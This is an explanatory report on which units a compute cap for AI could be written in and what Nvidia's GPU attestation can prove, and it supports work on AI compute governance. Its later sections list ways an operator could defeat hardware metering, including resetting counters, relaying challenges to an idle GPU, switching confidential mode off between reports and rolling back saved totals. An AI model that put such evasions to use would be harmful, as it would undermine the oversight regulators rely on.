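# Units for capping AI compute: what hardware can meter, what it can attest, and what a cap then limits

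## Compute caps and the units they are written in

A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to build an AI model, or how much an AI system may use while it runs. "Compute" is short for computing power, but people use it loosely to mean the chips, their speed, or the total work they do. Whoever writes a cap has to choose one of these meanings and set a numerical limit in a specific unit. Most proposals count arithmetic operations. A cap could also count the pieces of text a model processes, the time the chips run, the requests a model makes to outside software, or the electricity the machines draw. Different parts of the hardware and software produce these counts, so the choice of unit also determines whose count the rule relies on.

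### What the chips do

Large AI models run on AI accelerators. *Ai Accelerators*, a reference page from the engineering body IEEE, defines these as processors that do the mathematics of machine learning faster, and with less energy per operation, than a general-purpose central processing unit (CPU). The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), such as Nvidia's H100. Google makes its own kind, the TPU. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a TPU as basically a core that specialises in multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), attached to a stack of fast memory. Each group of four or eight TPUs connects to an ordinary CPU, called the host.

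A model consists mostly of matrices, and the numbers in them are its parameters, which are set during training. To process a piece of text, the chip represents it as a row of numbers and multiplies that row by one matrix after another. For each row, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so multiplying a row of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes about two million operations. *All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, gives the general rule as 2 × B × D × F operations for B rows of D numbers and a matrix with D rows and F columns.

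A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP counts depend partly on convention. A teaching slide on Netlib, an archive of numerical software, counts an addition or multiplication as one operation, a division or square root as four, and a logarithm as eight. It also distinguishes operations from clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip. The convention hardly matters for matrix work, which is almost entirely addition and multiplication.

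FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. That total assumes the chip works at full speed throughout, which real chips seldom do. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85 per cent of their advertised peak, while TPUs get closer to 95 per cent. Advertised speed multiplied by time is therefore an upper bound on the work done.

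### Training and inference

Accelerators do two main jobs in AI, training and inference. In training, the model processes large amounts of data, and after each batch the training program works backwards through the matrices to calculate how each parameter should change. In inference, the chip runs the finished model on input text to produce an answer, which takes only the forward calculation.

A single training run takes far more compute than a single use of the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen. But popular models are used so heavily that inference takes more compute in total than training. The paper cites estimates of inference's share, mostly from around 2021, that range from 60 per cent of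 the energy Google used for machine learning to 90 per cent of the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

Proposed limits have still concentrated on training. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of compute. It adds that inference would need monitoring too if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, since such a system does its damage when somebody runs it. A training run has a start, an end and one large total, but inference is a stream of small jobs for many users, so it is much less obvious what to add up.

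### Why policy reached for compute

Developers have found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so they have spent more on it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Data and algorithms also matter, but anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making them. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that the other inputs to AI are not.

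Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. By one calculation, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Smaller sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. It also cites a search by the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites of about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large facilities, so a determined government could find more, but the figure is a reason not to assume that detectable sites have already been located.

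Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip's capacity is finite, and no one else can use the part that one customer is using. The owner can also refuse a customer or, as a last resort, disconnect the chip from the network. No one can similarly cut off access to a paper that thousands of people have downloaded.

The claim that compute is quantifiable covers two measurements. Anyone with access to a data centre can count the chips and look up their speed, which gives the computation the hardware *could* perform. A cap on use needs the harder measurement, how much computation actually went into a particular model, and this requires some record of what the chips did. Sastry and colleagues make this distinction and note that methods for the second measurement lack a full standard. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the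 approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### Thresholds and caps

A threshold triggers duties, while a cap stops work. Both can use the same number and unit, and writers often use "threshold" for both.

Heim and Koessler defend using a training compute threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the test results would then guide what safety measures the developer must take. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and say that it should generally not determine those measures by itself. They are also fairly relaxed about how exactly developers count compute, because the training compute of leading models grows about fourfold a year.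 At that pace, an error of a factor of two is equivalent to six months of growth, which is tolerable for a first filter.

A cap is stricter than a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with both. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and require neither for smaller runs. The draft calls both figures thresholds, but the higher one works as a cap.

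A state can enforce such a cap through inspectors and courts, or it can build the cap into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof "FLOP caps" in the hardware that would block a training run from exceeding its limit. The hardware would need to count operations during the run, because an estimate at the end would come too late to stop it. If the count were off by a factor of two, the chip would either halt a lawful run at half its permitted compute or let a run use twice the permitted amount.

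A cap can also limit the rate of computation instead of the total. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention figures of 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster's capacity and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A slower cluster would take longer to reach the same total, so a limit on speed restricts the total only if running time is also limited.

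Besides limiting total FLOP, the treaty draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At their peak 16-bit rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the total at which approval must be sought, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. The hardware limit therefore slows a secret violation, but it does not measure how much compute is used.

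### One request, followed through the machine

Operations are the natural unit for capping training. A cap on a model in daily use could be written in other units, and we can see where each one comes from by following a single request.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent whether tomorrow's 9:10 train is running. An agent is a language model with software that lets it take several steps and use other programs. The message arrives at a server, where a CPU handles it first. *Why Does AI Need a GPU?*, a practitioner's newsletter by theaiengineer, explains that the CPU runs the web server and cuts the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. Software on the CPU can count the tokens at this point, and commercial services already do. Sastry and colleagues note that many AI companies charge by the token to account for the compute behind each answer.

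The CPU sends the tokens to the accelerators. How To Scale Your Model describes a model with 200 billion parameters spread over 32 TPUs. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP, excluding some further arithmetic that relates the tokens to one another. The chips can process the question's tokens together, but they generate the answer one token at a time and must fetch all the parameters from memory for each one. Fetching the parameters takes about 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token would take the 32 chips about a twentieth of a millisecond at peak speed.

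Operations and running time are two more units available here, but they give different measures of the same work. If this user had the chips to herself, the chips would spend nearly all their running time moving data rather than doing arithmetic. Operators avoid this waste by processing many users' tokens in the same step, and on most TPUs arithmetic takes as long as fetching data at about 240 tokens per step. Everyone in the batch then shares the running time, so someone has to decide how much of it to attribute to the question about the train. Ansari reports that H100s already contain counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and power.

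The model first writes a tool call, a request for outside software to do something, here to look up a timetable. The accelerator processes this call like any other text. A program on the CPU recognises it as a call, sends it over the network, and can count it. The railway's computers do the lookup, so their work is not counted among the agent's operations. A clock that started with the user's message keeps running during the lookup, although the accelerators may be idle or busy with other people's questions. When the timetable comes back, the CPU splits it into tokens, and the model reads them and writes its reply.

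If the model read 900 tokens and wrote 100, the exchange took about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, less than half a second of work for one H100 at peak speed. Writing the 100 tokens occupied all 32 TPUs for at least one second. The exchange included one tool call. Every step also drew electricity. Facilities already meter their power, Ansari notes, but a building's meter records this request together with all the others and the cooling.

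### A budget that hardware can meter

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) made the choice of unit a formal condition. The paper proposes a way for the people an AI agent affects to decide, period by period, whether it may keep running. A favourable decision releases a compute budget as a compute licence, a signed message that names the model, the amount, the time window and the policy. The device halts when the agent has used up the budget or the window closes.

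The scheme relies on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its own identity and state, to let someone at a distance check what the agent consumed. Chandra and colleagues require a budget in a unit that hardware can meter, because "attestation can only witness metered quantities". An amount of "abstract compute" does not qualify, because it has no countable event behind it. They name four units that do: FLOP, tokens, running time and the number of tool calls. They do not list energy. In the train example, software on the CPU counted the tokens and tool calls, which leaves open what a chip could attest for each of these units and what a cap in that unit would then limit.

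## What an AI chip's attestation report proves

Nvidia's recent AI chips already support attestation. The feature is part of confidential computing, which lets a company rent somebody else's GPUs without the owner seeing its data or model. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Before the customer sends anything secret, remote attestation proves that the chip is genuine and that its protections are on. A regulator checking a compute cap would use the same mechanism to find out how much work the chip had done.

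### From the fused key to the signed report

Nvidia publishes only an outline of the procedure. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the details on an H100, a Hopper-generation chip, by intercepting messages between it and Nvidia's software. The next generation, Blackwell, keeps the same scheme but divides some of the work differently among the chip's internal processors.

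The procedure starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on each chip. The chip uses this secret number to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the private key never reaches any software or the chip's own firmware or the machine around it. Nvidia also issues each chip a certificate, a signed statement that its public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

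Whenever the chip starts, it loads its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. A small program in permanent memory runs first and checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run. An earlier piece checks each later one in the same way. The chip also computes a hash of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. Security engineers call this hash a "measurement", although it does not measure an amount of anything.

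The chip then combines its fused secret with some of these hashes to derive a second key, the attestation key, for signing reports. Because the firmware's hash goes into this key, altered firmware would produce a different one. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, linking the two.

The verifier, which checks the chip, can be a program on the customer's side or a service that Nvidia runs. It first collects a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. Some of the certificates come from the driver, the software through which the computer operates the GPU. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

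Next, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip puts the number into its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key. Without the random number, a dishonest operator could save a good report, tamper with the machine and then send the old report to anyone who asked.

The report contains 64 records and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions. Each record holds the hash of one component or group of settings. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of reference values for those versions, which are the hashes that a properly configured chip should have. It compares each record with the list, and a single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready.

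The verifier relies on Nvidia to make the keys, publish the reference values and run the revocation service. A matching hash proves that the chip is running the firmware version Nvidia released, but outsiders cannot inspect what that version does, because Nvidia keeps most of the firmware secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, points out that authentic firmware can still have security holes. A government that did not trust an American manufacturer would have to accept many of Nvidia's assurances without being able to check them.

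### What the report leaves out

The report is detailed about the chip's state and contains nothing about its work:

| Fact about the chip | In the report? |
|---|---|
| It is a genuine Nvidia GPU | Yes, through the fused key and the certificates |
| Which firmware and driver versions it uses | Yes, as version identifiers and hashes |
| Whether its security settings are correct | Yes, as hashes of selected settings |
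| Whether it is in full confidential mode or developer mode | Yes |
| Which program or AI model it ran | No |
| How many operations it performed, or for how long | No |

A count of the operations a chip has performed would not fit easily into the existing records. Comparing hashes works for firmware because the verifier already knows the correct hash. A verifier would not know the operation count beforehand, so a hash of it would be useless. The chip would have to include the count itself in the report and sign it.

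A metered chip would also have to keep reporting after startup. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so that it does not slow down the work that follows. A startup report can show that the machine was in order before the work began, but a count of the compute used is informative only afterwards.

### Why the counters are off

GPUs have built-in performance counters. Each is a register, a small store on the chip, that counts an event such as a clock cycle or a matrix instruction. Programmers read them to find slow parts of their code. In full confidential mode, the hardware disables all performance counters. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms this for both generations.

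The counters could enable a side-channel attack, in which someone learns a secret from the by-products of a computation. For instance, the number of times a chip reads its memory while running a model depends partly on the size of the model's layers. Someone who can watch that number change may be able to work out the model's design without seeing it.

This concern is older than confidential computing. After researchers showed in 2018 that such attacks on GPUs were practical, Nvidia changed its drivers so that only administrators could read the counters by default, according to an Nvidia support page. This stops one ordinary user from spying on another, but it does not protect a customer who rents a GPU in the cloud, because there the administrator works for the machine's owner, and confidential computing is supposed to keep the owner out.

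In confidential mode, a firewall on the chip also hides most of the other registers from the owner. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read through the H100's whole register space from outside the protected area, in about four million reads. The share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error code was 7.94 per cent in normal mode and 0.02 per cent in confidential mode.

Nvidia also offers a developer mode, CC-DevTools, which turns the counters back on so that programmers can tune their code. The company's own accounts differ on which protections this mode removes. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption stays on and only the block on the counters is lifted, while Nvidia writes in a blog post on the H100 that the mode disables security protections. A verifier can detect the mode in either case. Nvidia (2025) states in the release notes for its R580 driver that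 a GPU started in developer mode is clearly identified and that "the attestation will fail", so an operator cannot have working counters and a passing report at the same time.

A regulator would gain little by writing its own checking rules to accept chips in developer mode, because the counter readings would still go to the programmer's tuning software and never enter the signed report. The regulator would have a signed statement that the counters were on and an unsigned number from the developer.

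Software can still read a clock in confidential mode. Nvidia (2025) warns in an operations guide that the usual functions for timing GPU work are inaccurate in this mode, and some AI software has switched to reading the chip's global timer directly. But this reading also goes to the program that reads the timer and does not appear in the attestation report.

Newer products have not changed this. The R610 driver lets an administrator give chosen users access to the counters, but it does so through software permissions, and in confidential mode the hardware disables the counters. For the chips after Blackwell, Nvidia has worked on protecting more hardware at once. Nvidia says that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, extends confidential computing across the whole rack. In a conference talk in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented ways to attest such a rack as a single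 system, as well as "out-of-band" attestation, which uses a separate management channel. A regulator might find that channel useful, because the request would not have to pass through the developer's own software. But neither development adds a signed count of work, and no Nvidia chip or driver released by late 2026 appears to restore the counters in full confidential mode.

The privacy argument is weaker against a meter than against a tuning tool. A tuning tool reads many counters at short intervals, and the pattern of readings over time reveals the model. A cap might need only one total per day, which would reveal far less. In principle, a chip could keep its detailed counters off and still sign a coarse total, although this would require new metering hardware or firmware.

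### From the chip to the program

The GPU's report does not identify the program that ran, but a report from the CPU next to it can help do so. Nvidia's confidential mode requires an AMD or Intel server CPU with its own TEE. On these CPUs, the protected area holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and programs. When the virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes the machine's initial contents and can later sign a report containing that hash.

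The verifier checks the CPU's and GPU's reports together. The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU's report shows that this software is using a genuine chip in the right mode. The customer sends in secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after these checks pass. Nvidia also has a version for containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for this version describe it as a way to run AI workloads on infrastructure the customer does not trust.

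A program in the virtual machine can also sign its own statements. It generates a key pair and has the CPU include a fingerprint of the public key in its report. Anyone who has checked the report then knows that a message signed with the private key came from that program, running in that protected area. In the train example, the software that split the question into tokens could run this way and sign a receipt for 900 tokens read and 100 written.

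Such a receipt is accurate only if the program that issues it counts correctly. The hash shows which program is running, but to check how it counts, somebody has to examine its source code and confirm that the code produces a program with the same hash. A program with a bug that skips every tenth request will issue wrong receipts with valid signatures. The hash covers only what was in the virtual machine at the start, so any code that the program loads later has to be hashed separately.

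The program can count only the events it handles. Tokens and tool calls pass through it, but the arithmetic happens on the GPU, where the counters are off. To report FLOP, the program would have to calculate them from the size of the model and the number of tokens. The signature would then prove which program made the calculation, but the number would still be an estimate.

The report does not cover work done outside the protected area. The machine's owner can turn confidential mode off with a command and a reset, run anything, and turn it on again, and the next report will show nothing wrong. A rule could require chips to stay in confidential mode all the time, which would reduce performance only slightly. In Nvidia's tests of a large language model on Blackwell Ultra chips, the mode reduced each GPU's output by between 1 and 7.5 per cent. The regulator would still need a way to know that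 nobody had switched the mode off between two reports.

Confidential computing is also difficult to use for enforcing a cap because Nvidia designed it to protect the customer, who controls the virtual machine, from the owner of the hardware. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, which is reasonable when the customer is the one who needs protection. Under a cap, the customer is the developer whose work the regulator wants to count, and a large developer may own the hardware too. The counting program would therefore have to run on the same machine as the developer's training code but be protected from it.

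### Four conditions for attesting a quantity

Suppose a regulator wants a signed statement that a chip performed no more than a certain number of operations in a week. For the statement to be worth anything, four conditions have to hold:

1. The quantity is a defined event that the device can detect.
2. The counter is inside the trust boundary, the line around the components whose reports the verifier is prepared to believe.
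3. Nobody can reset the count or roll it back without the verifier noticing.
4. The signed reading belongs to a known device, time and workload.

A clock tick and the execution of one matrix instruction are both defined events, because a circuit can add one to a register each time either happens. The definition also has to set how much each event counts, since a division, for instance, may count as one operation or several. Even with a clear definition, the counter may be inaccurate.

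The trust boundary has to include both the counter and the path from the counter to the signature. Today a reading leaves the GPU and passes through a driver and a tuning program before anyone could sign it, and a developer who controls this software can change the number on the way. Encrypting the traffic does not prevent all interference. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the H100 exchange commands through shared memory whose contents are encrypted, but some of the bookkeeping is not. Someone who controls the machine could change the bookkeeping to reorder, repeat or drop commands. It would be safer for the chip to copy the count directly into its own report and sign it there. Any such boundary also depends on the hardware withstanding physical attack, and Nvidia's confidential mode is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

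Confidential computing requires the GPU to reset between customers, wiping its memory and internal state so that the next customer cannot read the previous one's data. The reset would also return an ordinary usage counter to zero, so an operator approaching a limit could reset the chip to avoid it. To prevent this, the chip could keep the total in memory that survives a reset and can only go up. It could also keep a permanent count of its resets, so that a verifier would at least see that one had occurred. A program that saves its own total to disk has a similar weakness, because the operator can replace the saved total with last week's copy. Encryption does not prevent this, because last week's copy was also validly encrypted.

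The signature shows which chip produced a reading, but the regulator also has to know that this chip did the work. An operator with two GPUs could train a model on one and pass the regulator's challenge to the other, which has been idle. The idle GPU's answer would be genuine and fresh, but it would not cover the training. Nertney and Gilson list such relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still has to solve. A register of all the chips at a site would help, provided that every chip on it had to answer.

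The random number in the challenge shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but this applies to only one reading. A weekly total requires readings at the start and end of the week, and evidence that the counter was not reset between them. The operator might also decline to answer the second challenge, since confidential computing does not guarantee that a machine will be available. The rule would then have to treat a missing report as a breach, even though a broken network card can also stop a report from arriving.

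Linking the operation count to a workload requires the hash of the program that ran. At present that hash comes from the CPU, while the count would come from the GPU, so someone has to join the two reports and show that they describe the same session. If the chip ran several programs during the week, a single total would not show how many operations each one used.

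## Why compute in the abstract cannot be attested

Chandra and colleagues assert that "'abstract compute' is not attestable" without proving it, although their paper does prove theorems about the incentives of the people who decide on the budget. A fuller version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A device can vouch for a quantity only if it has a record of that quantity.
2. It gets such a record by counting events, such as clock ticks or matrix instructions.
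3. An amount of abstract compute does not specify which events count, or how much each one adds.
4. Therefore no device has a record of abstract compute, and none can vouch for it.

A chip could sign any number that somebody typed in, but the signature would prove only that somebody typed it. The third premise is close to a definition, so the argument is hard to dispute, but it matters only if people who talk about compute in general leave the events unspecified. They may mean the operations that a task requires, useful work regardless of the hardware, or "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as additional compute.

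### The operations a task requires

Suppose a cap refers to the size of the job, such as the number of operations it takes to multiply two matrices, A and B. If we cut each matrix into four equal blocks, the method taught in school computes the top-left block of the product as A11 × B11 + A12 × B21. Each of the other three blocks also takes two multiplications and one addition, so the whole product takes eight block multiplications and four block additions.

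In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications. His method first adds and subtracts blocks, then multiplies seven of the combinations, such as (A11 + A22) × (B11 + B22), and finally adds and subtracts the results to get the four blocks of the answer. This takes 18 block additions instead of four, but adding two large blocks is far cheaper than multiplying them. The same trick also works inside each of the seven multiplications. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the totals are roughly:

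| Method | Block multiplications | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 8 | 137 billion |
| Strassen's method, used once | 7 | 120 billion |
| Strassen's method, used again inside each block | 49 smaller ones, instead of 64 | 105 billion |

All three methods give the same answer, apart from rounding, but a counter on the chip would correctly record a different number of operations for each. The task therefore has no single operation count that a chip could report.

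One could define the task's size as the smallest number of operations that any method needs, but nobody knows that number. To multiply two matrices with n rows and columns, the school method takes a number of operations proportional to n^3, and Strassen's takes about n^2.81. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) cites a record of about n^2.37. If the record were used as the minimum, each improvement would shrink the official size of every past training run. The minimum also depends on the numbers in the matrices. If both contain only zeros, the answer requires no arithmetic, but a chip that follows the school method still does 137 billion operations.

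The gap between methods has mattered little in practice so far. Komargodski and colleagues consider the fast methods unlikely to become practical, because they need a lot of memory or help only with enormous matrices. The usual formula for AI workloads, 2 × B × D × F, gives a definite number because engineers have agreed to count operations by the school method.

### Useful work on any hardware

Someone who speaks of compute in general may have in mind a unit like the kilowatt-hour, which is the same whichever power station produced it. Cloud companies and traders want such a unit so that they can compare prices for different chips. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, surveyed the attempts and added one of their own, for a network of computing sites called D-PIN. They found at least five different units that share the name "standard compute unit",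 or SCU. The main proposals they describe measure quite different things:

| Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|
| SCU of the exchange operator CME and Silicon Data | One hour of an H100 working in a 16-bit format, with fixed factors for converting other chips |
| Kohlenberg's SCU | A weighted score for matrix speed, CPU speed, memory size and memory speed, with the H100 set to 1 |
| DataCanvas's DCU | A peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, multiplied by one hour |
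| Tianyi Cloud's SCU | A reference GPU's speed multiplied by its bandwidth, with weights that depend on the task |
| COIL's NCU | 20 kilowatt-hours of certified, delivered computing |
| D-PIN SCU | A score for speed, memory, connections and energy efficiency, corrected for heat, faults and load |

A chip could attest to part of some of these units. For CME's unit, it could report its chip model and running time, and the verifier could look up the conversion factor in a table. But the factor doesn't depend on anything that happens on the chip. CME's planned futures contracts, which still needed regulatory approval when Li and colleagues wrote, avoid conversion. Each covers 730 hours of one chip model, with prices based on either the H100 or the newer B200.

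A chip's score under Kohlenberg's formula depends heavily on the choice of units. The formula gives matrix speed a weight of 50 per cent and memory speed a weight of 20 per cent, but it expresses matrix speed in trillions of operations per second (989 for the H100) and memory speed in gigabytes per second (3,350). Memory speed therefore supplies 56 per cent of the H100's score and matrix speed only 41 per cent. If the formula used terabytes per second instead, memory speed would contribute almost nothing.

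Li and colleagues found that conversion factors calibrated from measurements differed from those projected from datasheets by 10.5 per cent for Nvidia's H200 and by 74.2 per cent for AMD's MI300X. They conclude that a unit needs regular calibration against real performance. That would make the factors more realistic, but somebody would still have to choose the test job, because the relative speed of two chips depends on the job.

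It is harder to prove that work was useful than to prove that it was done. Komargodski and colleagues designed a protocol that lets a computer prove that it has multiplied matrices, whatever its hardware. The computer uses a fresh random number and its two matrices to generate noise, which it adds to both matrices. It multiplies the noisy matrices block by block and computes a hash of the intermediate results. Then it removes the effect of the noise to get the product of the original matrices. A hash below a set threshold counts as a proof, so a computer that does more multiplications finds more proofs. But because of the noise, multiplying two matrices full of zeros takes as much work as multiplying any others of the same size, so a proof doesn't show that the work was useful. For large matrices the protocol adds almost no computation, although its security rests on an unproved conjecture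 that there is no shortcut to the intermediate results.

Pearl, a cryptocurrency network that uses this protocol, advertises that its miners run AI while doing the multiplications that earn them coins. For *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) wrote a mining program that multiplies random numbers and does no AI work. A group of miners who pool their work accepted 44 of the program's results, from Nvidia and AMD chips. The protocol checks that the multiplication is correct, but not where the matrices came from.

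Basu also found no sign of AI software in the most common mining program. From this he concludes that the network, with the computing power of about 320,000 GPUs, produced no useful AI work. This is an extrapolation, since some miners may run other programs, but the proofs would look the same whether or not the work was useful. A simple statistical test for AI-like matrices would not distinguish the two cases, because a miner can draw random numbers that resemble a model's parameters with almost no extra computation.

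### Effective compute

Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by a factor for how much more efficient its algorithms are than those of a reference year. Suppose two developers each use 10^24 FLOP on identical chips. The first uses algorithms from the reference year. The second uses algorithms that reach the same test score with a third of the operations, so its run counts as 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

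The chips' counters would show the same total for both developers. The factor of three comes from a comparison with a training run that the second developer's chips never performed. Researchers can estimate this factor by training models with both methods, but the estimate may depend on the test they use and the size of the models. Some improvements do not change the program at all. If a developer replaces poor training text with the same amount of better text, the chips perform the same number of operations and produce a more capable model.

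A regulator could publish a factor for each known method and multiply the signed operation count by that factor. It would then need to know which method each developer used, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. The signature would cover only the operation count, not the factor, which the regulator would have to estimate.

### Ethereum gas

Gas, a unit that millions of Ethereum transactions already use, may be the best counterexample to the claim of Chandra and colleagues. Ethereum is a public network on which people send money and run small programs called smart contracts. Its documentation, *Gas and fees*, defines gas as the unit of computational effort that an operation requires. Computers whose operators do not trust one another calculate exactly the same gas use for each transaction, even though gas does not measure seconds, joules or FLOP.

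They can agree because every program runs on the Ethereum Virtual Machine, a simulated computer with a fixed set of instructions, and a published schedule sets how much gas each instruction uses. The sender of a transaction caps its computation by setting a gas limit. A simple payment uses 21,000 gas, so a sender who allows 50,000 gets 29,000 back. If a program reaches the limit before it finishes, the network stops it, undoes its changes and keeps the fee.

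No device has to attest to the gas count. OneKey's *What is Gas?* explains that every full node, meaning a computer that checks the whole network, repeats the same calculations. Each node therefore makes its own count and doesn't have to trust anyone else's. Repeating the work is practical for a payment but not for a large training run, because every party that wanted to check a run of 10^24 FLOP would have to perform another 10^24 FLOP.

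Ethereum's developers also have to decide how much gas to charge for each instruction. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *New gas cost proposal for EIP-7904* (2026) derived prices from measured running times, assuming that the network should process 60 million gas per second. At that rate, an instruction that takes a microsecond costs 60 gas. With a target of 100 million gas per second, it would cost 100.

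The developers later dropped the proposal because faster software already let the instructions it covered meet the higher target at their old prices. But they are changing other prices in the Glamsterdam upgrade. Silva and Dietrichs (2025) admit in *EIP-8007* that the time the network spends per unit of gas varies widely between instructions. The upgrade would raise the price of creating an account from 25,000 to 183,600 gas, because each new account adds data that the nodes must store. It would also count gas for new stored data separately from other gas, since a program can store a lot and calculate little, or the reverse. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), the developers had not set a date for the main network by late November.

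### Counting instructions in an enclave

A trusted execution environment can remove the need for everyone to repeat the work. *AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) considers a customer who pays a stranger to run a program. The stranger has a reason to overstate the work, and the customer to understate it. The AccTEE system runs the program in an enclave, Intel's name for a protected area on its CPUs, and produces a count that both sides can trust.

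The program has to be in WebAssembly, a low-level language that works on many kinds of computer. A tool divides it into stretches of code that always run from start to finish. At the end of each stretch, the tool inserts an instruction that raises a counter by the number of instructions in the stretch. The counter's name appears nowhere else in the program, so WebAssembly's rules prevent the program from changing it. The same program and input produce the same count on every machine.

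Goltzsche and colleagues also considered simpler measures. Counting finished tasks works only if the tasks are all alike, and CPU time depends on the speed of the CPU. An earlier system, *VeriCount*, measured CPU time in an enclave and slowed programs by an average of 3.62 per cent. Unlike an instruction count, this measurement depends on a clock. Goltzsche and colleagues object that software outside the enclave can delay the response to a request for the time, so a dishonest provider could inflate the bill.

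Counting adds about 4 per cent to the running time on average and at most 10 per cent. In tests, programs in the enclave took 2.1 times as long on average as ordinary programs, and the slowdown was worst for programs too large for the enclave's 93 megabytes of usable memory.

The count also needs weights, because instructions differ in how much work they cause. About three-quarters of the instructions that Goltzsche and colleagues timed took fewer than ten clock cycles, while a few took more than 50. The time to read from memory isn't fixed, and in a large memory, reading from random places can take up to 1,700 times as long as reading in order. AccTEE includes a list of weights in the software that the enclave attests, and both parties have to accept it before the work begins.

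AccTEE counts the work of a particular program, so a customer who switched from the school method to Strassen's would get a different count for the same task. It also doesn't count the GPU's arithmetic, a limit it shares with any counting program on the CPU.

### Proving a computation

Cryptographic proofs let someone who has done a computation convince a verifier that the result is correct. They require no trusted hardware, and checking them takes the verifier much less computation than repeating the work. Freivalds' algorithm is a simple check of this kind, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses it to check matrix multiplications on GPUs. If a GPU reports that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random column of numbers, multiplies it by B, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times the original column.

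For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 100 million operations, compared with 137 billion to redo the multiplication. With a random column of zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing twenty checks, each with a new random column, is less than one in a million. GPUs round their results, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences.

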